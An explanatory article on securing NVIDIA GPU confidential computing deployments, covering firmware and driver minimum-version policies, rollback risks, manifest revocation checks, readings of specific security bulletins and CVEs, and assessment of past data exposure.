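A GPU can refuse an old signed release only if it has received NVIDIA's revocation of that release. Once a Hopper server that uses confidential computing has bundle 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a list of the firmware and driver versions that work together. This could mean that the hardware rejects the older bundle, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. A customer should ask which, because losing support would not deter a dishonest operator from installing the older bundle.

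The host could also try to replace the FMC and GSP-RM with an older signed pair, since the driver places them in memory that the host can change. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists an error for this kind of mismatch, where the driver version in the GPU's report differs from the version the driver itself gives, and a similar error for the VBIOS. Even if an attacker made the old firmware report a newer version number, its hashes should not match the newer version's manifest.

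### Choosing minimum versions

A customer can reject old releases that NVIDIA's verifier still accepts by adding a rule to its own policy:

*accept the GPU only if its version ≥ the minimum version*

The rule needs some care because NVIDIA maintains several driver series at once. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists three Windows driver versions that fix the flaws NVIDIA disclosed in September 2026: 582.78, 610.88 and 616.56. A customer who set a single minimum of 582.78 would also accept unrepaired drivers from the 610 series. Linux drivers come in several series too, so the customer needs a minimum for each series or a short list of accepted versions.

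VBIOS versions depend on the GPU model. The table gives the versions that NVIDIA required for confidential computing in August 2025, with driver 580.65.06.

| GPU | Required VBIOS |
|---|---|
| H800 | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
| H20 | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H100 and H200 | 96.00.D9.00.XX |
| B200 | 97.00.C5.00.XX |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 98.02.81.00.01 |

The parts of these version numbers are hexadecimal, so D9 (217) is higher than 5E (94). A customer who applied the H800's minimum to every Hopper GPU would accept an H100 with firmware much older than its own minimum, and one who applied the H100's minimum would reject an H800 that meets NVIDIA's requirement. These were the minimum versions for the feature in 2025, and a later bulletin may require newer ones.

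According to the same release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to and from its external memory chips. This should protect the data if an attacker reaches the connections between the GPU and those chips on the circuit board.

### Working through a bulletin

The UAE Cyber Security Council summarises an NVIDIA bulletin about two flaws in Hopper servers with eight GPUs. Suppose a customer rents an H100 in such a server, which has firmware bundle 1.5.0. The customer could proceed as follows:

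1. **Identify the affected component.** One flaw, CVE-2024-0141, is in the GPU's VBIOS. The other, CVE-2024-0114, is in the HGX Management Controller, a separate controller in the server. The operator has to fix both.
2. **Find the fixed version.** Bundle 1.6.0 fixes both flaws, but it made GPUs more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus, a problem that NVIDIA solved in 1.7.0. By August 2025, confidential mode with the current driver required 1.8.0. The customer should therefore ask for 1.8.0 or later. The operator should try it on one server first, since NVIDIA supports no way back.
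3. **Raise the minimum version.** The GPU reports the version of its VBIOS, not of the bundle. For bundle 1.8.0, the VBIOS version starts with 96.00.D9.00. Once the customer makes this the minimum, its software rejects any H100 that the operator has not updated.
4. **Check the old manifest.** NVIDIA's compatibility matrix has a column for the status of each manifest. If the one for the old VBIOS is still valid, only the customer's own minimum keeps the flawed version out.
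5. **Decide whether the flaw exposed data.** NVIDIA lists only denial of service as an effect of the VBIOS flaw, so the customer has no reason to treat earlier data as leaked because of it. The controller flaw could disclose information, but the summary does not specify whose.

The severity scores, 6.8 for the VBIOS flaw and 8.1 for the controller flaw, are not enough to judge the risk to a cloud customer. To exploit the controller flaw, an attacker needs administrative access to the baseboard management controller. A cloud operator already has this access, so the requirement is less reassuring to its customers than it might be to an ordinary company. The customer should ask NVIDIA whether the limits that confidential mode places on the baseboard management controller also apply to the HGX Management Controller.

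### Checking whether NVIDIA has withdrawn a version

NVIDIA can revoke a manifest's certificate or put it on hold. Under the general standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift. NVIDIA's verification results include a warning when a certificate is on hold, and a customer should make sure its policy acts on this warning, at least until NVIDIA explains the reason for the hold. A manifest can also expire, in which case NVIDIA advises the user to update to a newer version.

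Having a manifest does not show that a version is still safe. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a page from the internet standards body IETF, explains how anyone can download the list of manifests from NVIDIA's public service. The page's example includes driver 535.104.05, which is several series older than the 580 driver. The customer still has to check the certificate's status.

Stored answers about revocation status can be out of date. A sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, so software that reuses it could miss a revocation for up to 24 hours. NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost for sites without an outside connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, the service runs on the customer's premises and stores manifests and revocation data. Before relying on it, a customer should find out how often it refreshes the data and who controls the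 updates.

### Deciding whether earlier data was exposed

The customer first needs to know which firmware each GPU was running when it processed the data. Customers should therefore keep the attestation results of every session, including the firmware versions and the device identifier. The risky period starts when the customer first used an affected version, because someone may have found the flaw before NVIDIA published the bulletin.

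The next step is to work out which secrets an attacker could have reached. Session keys are temporary, so the main concern is that an attacker stole one during the session and could decrypt all the data encrypted with it that the host had recorded.

Some systems limit this damage by changing keys during a session, but in August 2025 NVIDIA did not support this for Blackwell or for Hopper's eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode. Users of Protected PCIe had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, so one stolen key could expose a whole session's traffic on one path.

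A flaw that leaks the GPU's attestation key also casts doubt on the stored results, because an attacker could have forged them. Updating the measured firmware gives the GPU a new attestation key. The customer can then trust new reports, as long as the verifier rejects the old key and the fused secrets are still safe.

### The September 2026 driver bulletin

NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September 2026, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Ninety-eight were in the GPU display driver, which also runs data-centre GPUs, and 16 were in vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu describes the update as being for the older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards, but Security NEXT mentions no such limit.

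The most severe flaw, with a score of 9.9, was in the vGPU manager for Linux. It should matter little in the confidential modes described so far, because they assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine and do not trust the host's software.

NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 driver flaws high severity and 35 medium. They include out-of-bounds writes and integer overflows, and they affect both the kernel-mode driver and firmware. Security NEXT does not count the firmware flaws separately. Since a new driver fixes these flaws, the firmware is probably GSP-RM or another program in the driver package, which customers can update themselves.

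A flaw in the driver on the CPU has different consequences from one in the GPU's firmware. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198*, for example, describes a flaw in the Linux driver that could leak sensitive memory. The operator has no direct way to use such a flaw if only a program inside the virtual machine can exploit it, though it would still matter to a customer who runs programs for several clients. But the driver also reads queues and pointers from memory that the host can change, and a flaw in the code that reads them could let the operator attack the virtual machine.

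A flaw in GSP-RM could put the data in the GPU's memory at risk even if the virtual machine's software is sound. The GPU's report does not cover the kernel driver, so after repairing a flaw in the driver, the customer also has to update the driver measurements it expects from the CPU's attestation.

### How much the bulletins explain

*Security Bulletin* (2025), a reproduction of NVIDIA's October 2025 driver bulletin, lists six flaws and describes each in two sentences, one about the mistake and one about its possible effects. One entry names the video decoder as the faulty part, while others mention only the Linux driver. No entry indicates whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in confidential mode.

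Customers have trouble applying this information. In the NVIDIA forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone who manages GPUs on a financial company's isolated network asks whether a fix from May 2026 is mandatory there. The flaw has a score of 8.8 but requires local access. The label "local" is even less useful in confidential computing, because it covers both a program in the customer's virtual machine and the operator's host.

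OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, had to assess the same updates itself. It judged the Linux driver flaws more relevant to its members than those in two of NVIDIA's AI programs.

Customers also have to look for the bulletins. In another forum thread, *Security Bulletin*, a user was surprised that the forum did not mention a DGX Spark flaw. The reply was that NVIDIA does not automatically repost bulletins there and that customers should check its Product Security page regularly.

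### Firmware flaws in the DGX Spark and B300

On 25 November 2025, NVIDIA disclosed flaws in the DGX Spark's SROOT firmware, whose name suggests a secure root of trust. The most serious scored 9.3 and, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33187* (2025), let an attacker with privileged access reach protected areas of the chip.

GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a second flaw, a write outside the permitted memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33193* (2025) describes a third, scored 5.7, in which the firmware did not properly validate "integrity", but it does not specify the integrity of what. The OTA0 update fixes the flaws, according to BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform*.

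The DGX Spark does not offer confidential computing, so these flaws did not compromise it. They show, however, that NVIDIA was still making memory mistakes in security firmware in 2025. A SPARK proof at the Silver level should rule out such a write, so either NVIDIA did not prove this code or the proof did not cover the mistake. An assessor should ask whether data-centre GPUs share any of the SROOT code.

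INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a later flaw that also allows writes outside permitted memory, this time in the DGX Spark's system firmware, with a score of 8.2. In the same week, the Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed all DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13 as vulnerable.

The bulletin of 24 March 2026 covers the B300, a data-centre product that supports confidential computing. The flaw is in the "CX8 MCU", apparently a microcontroller for the ConnectX-8 network card. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026), an attacker could change "unsupported registries" and cause a "bad state", which might lead to denial of service or data tampering. The flaw's assigned category, debug modes that can override locks, is more informative than this description.

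The flaw's score of 5.9 is based on an attacker having high privileges, which a cloud operator may well have, and on no loss of confidentiality. If the attacker altered encrypted data on its way to the GPU, the authentication tag should expose the change, but the description does not identify the data at risk. Lutra Security lists versions up to 1.0 as affected, while Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives 1.4 as the fix. A customer should therefore require 1.4, because versions between the two may still be vulnerable.

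A customer can usually tell from descriptions like these which product is affected and which version fixes the flaw, but not how the flaw affects confidential mode. The customer has to ask NVIDIA whether the host can trigger the flaw in that mode, and whether an attacker could then read the GPU's memory, session keys or identity key.

### When no update can help

A firmware update cannot repair a boot ROM or replace a secret stored in the fuses. If someone stole the fused secret from which the GPU derives its attestation key, new firmware would not help, because a thief who also knew the derivation method and the new firmware's measurements could compute the new key.

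NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, and it advises anyone with a revoked GPU to stop using it and get a replacement. A cloud customer can move to another GPU, but should check that the provider has enough unaffected ones.

If a flaw affected every GPU of a model and NVIDIA left the certificates valid to avoid shutting out honest operators, customers would have to decide whether to reject that model. They might accept a flaw that requires physical access if they trust the operator's staff and buildings. Those safeguards would not help against a flaw that the operator can exploit with host software.

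Revocation also depends on someone noticing the theft, and a report forged with a stolen identity key looks genuine. NVIDIA's remote verifier could in principle check whether the same device identifier appears in two places at once, but it does not receive reports that customers verify locally. If NVIDIA cannot establish when the key was stolen, a cautious customer would have to treat everything it sent to a GPU with that identity as exposed.
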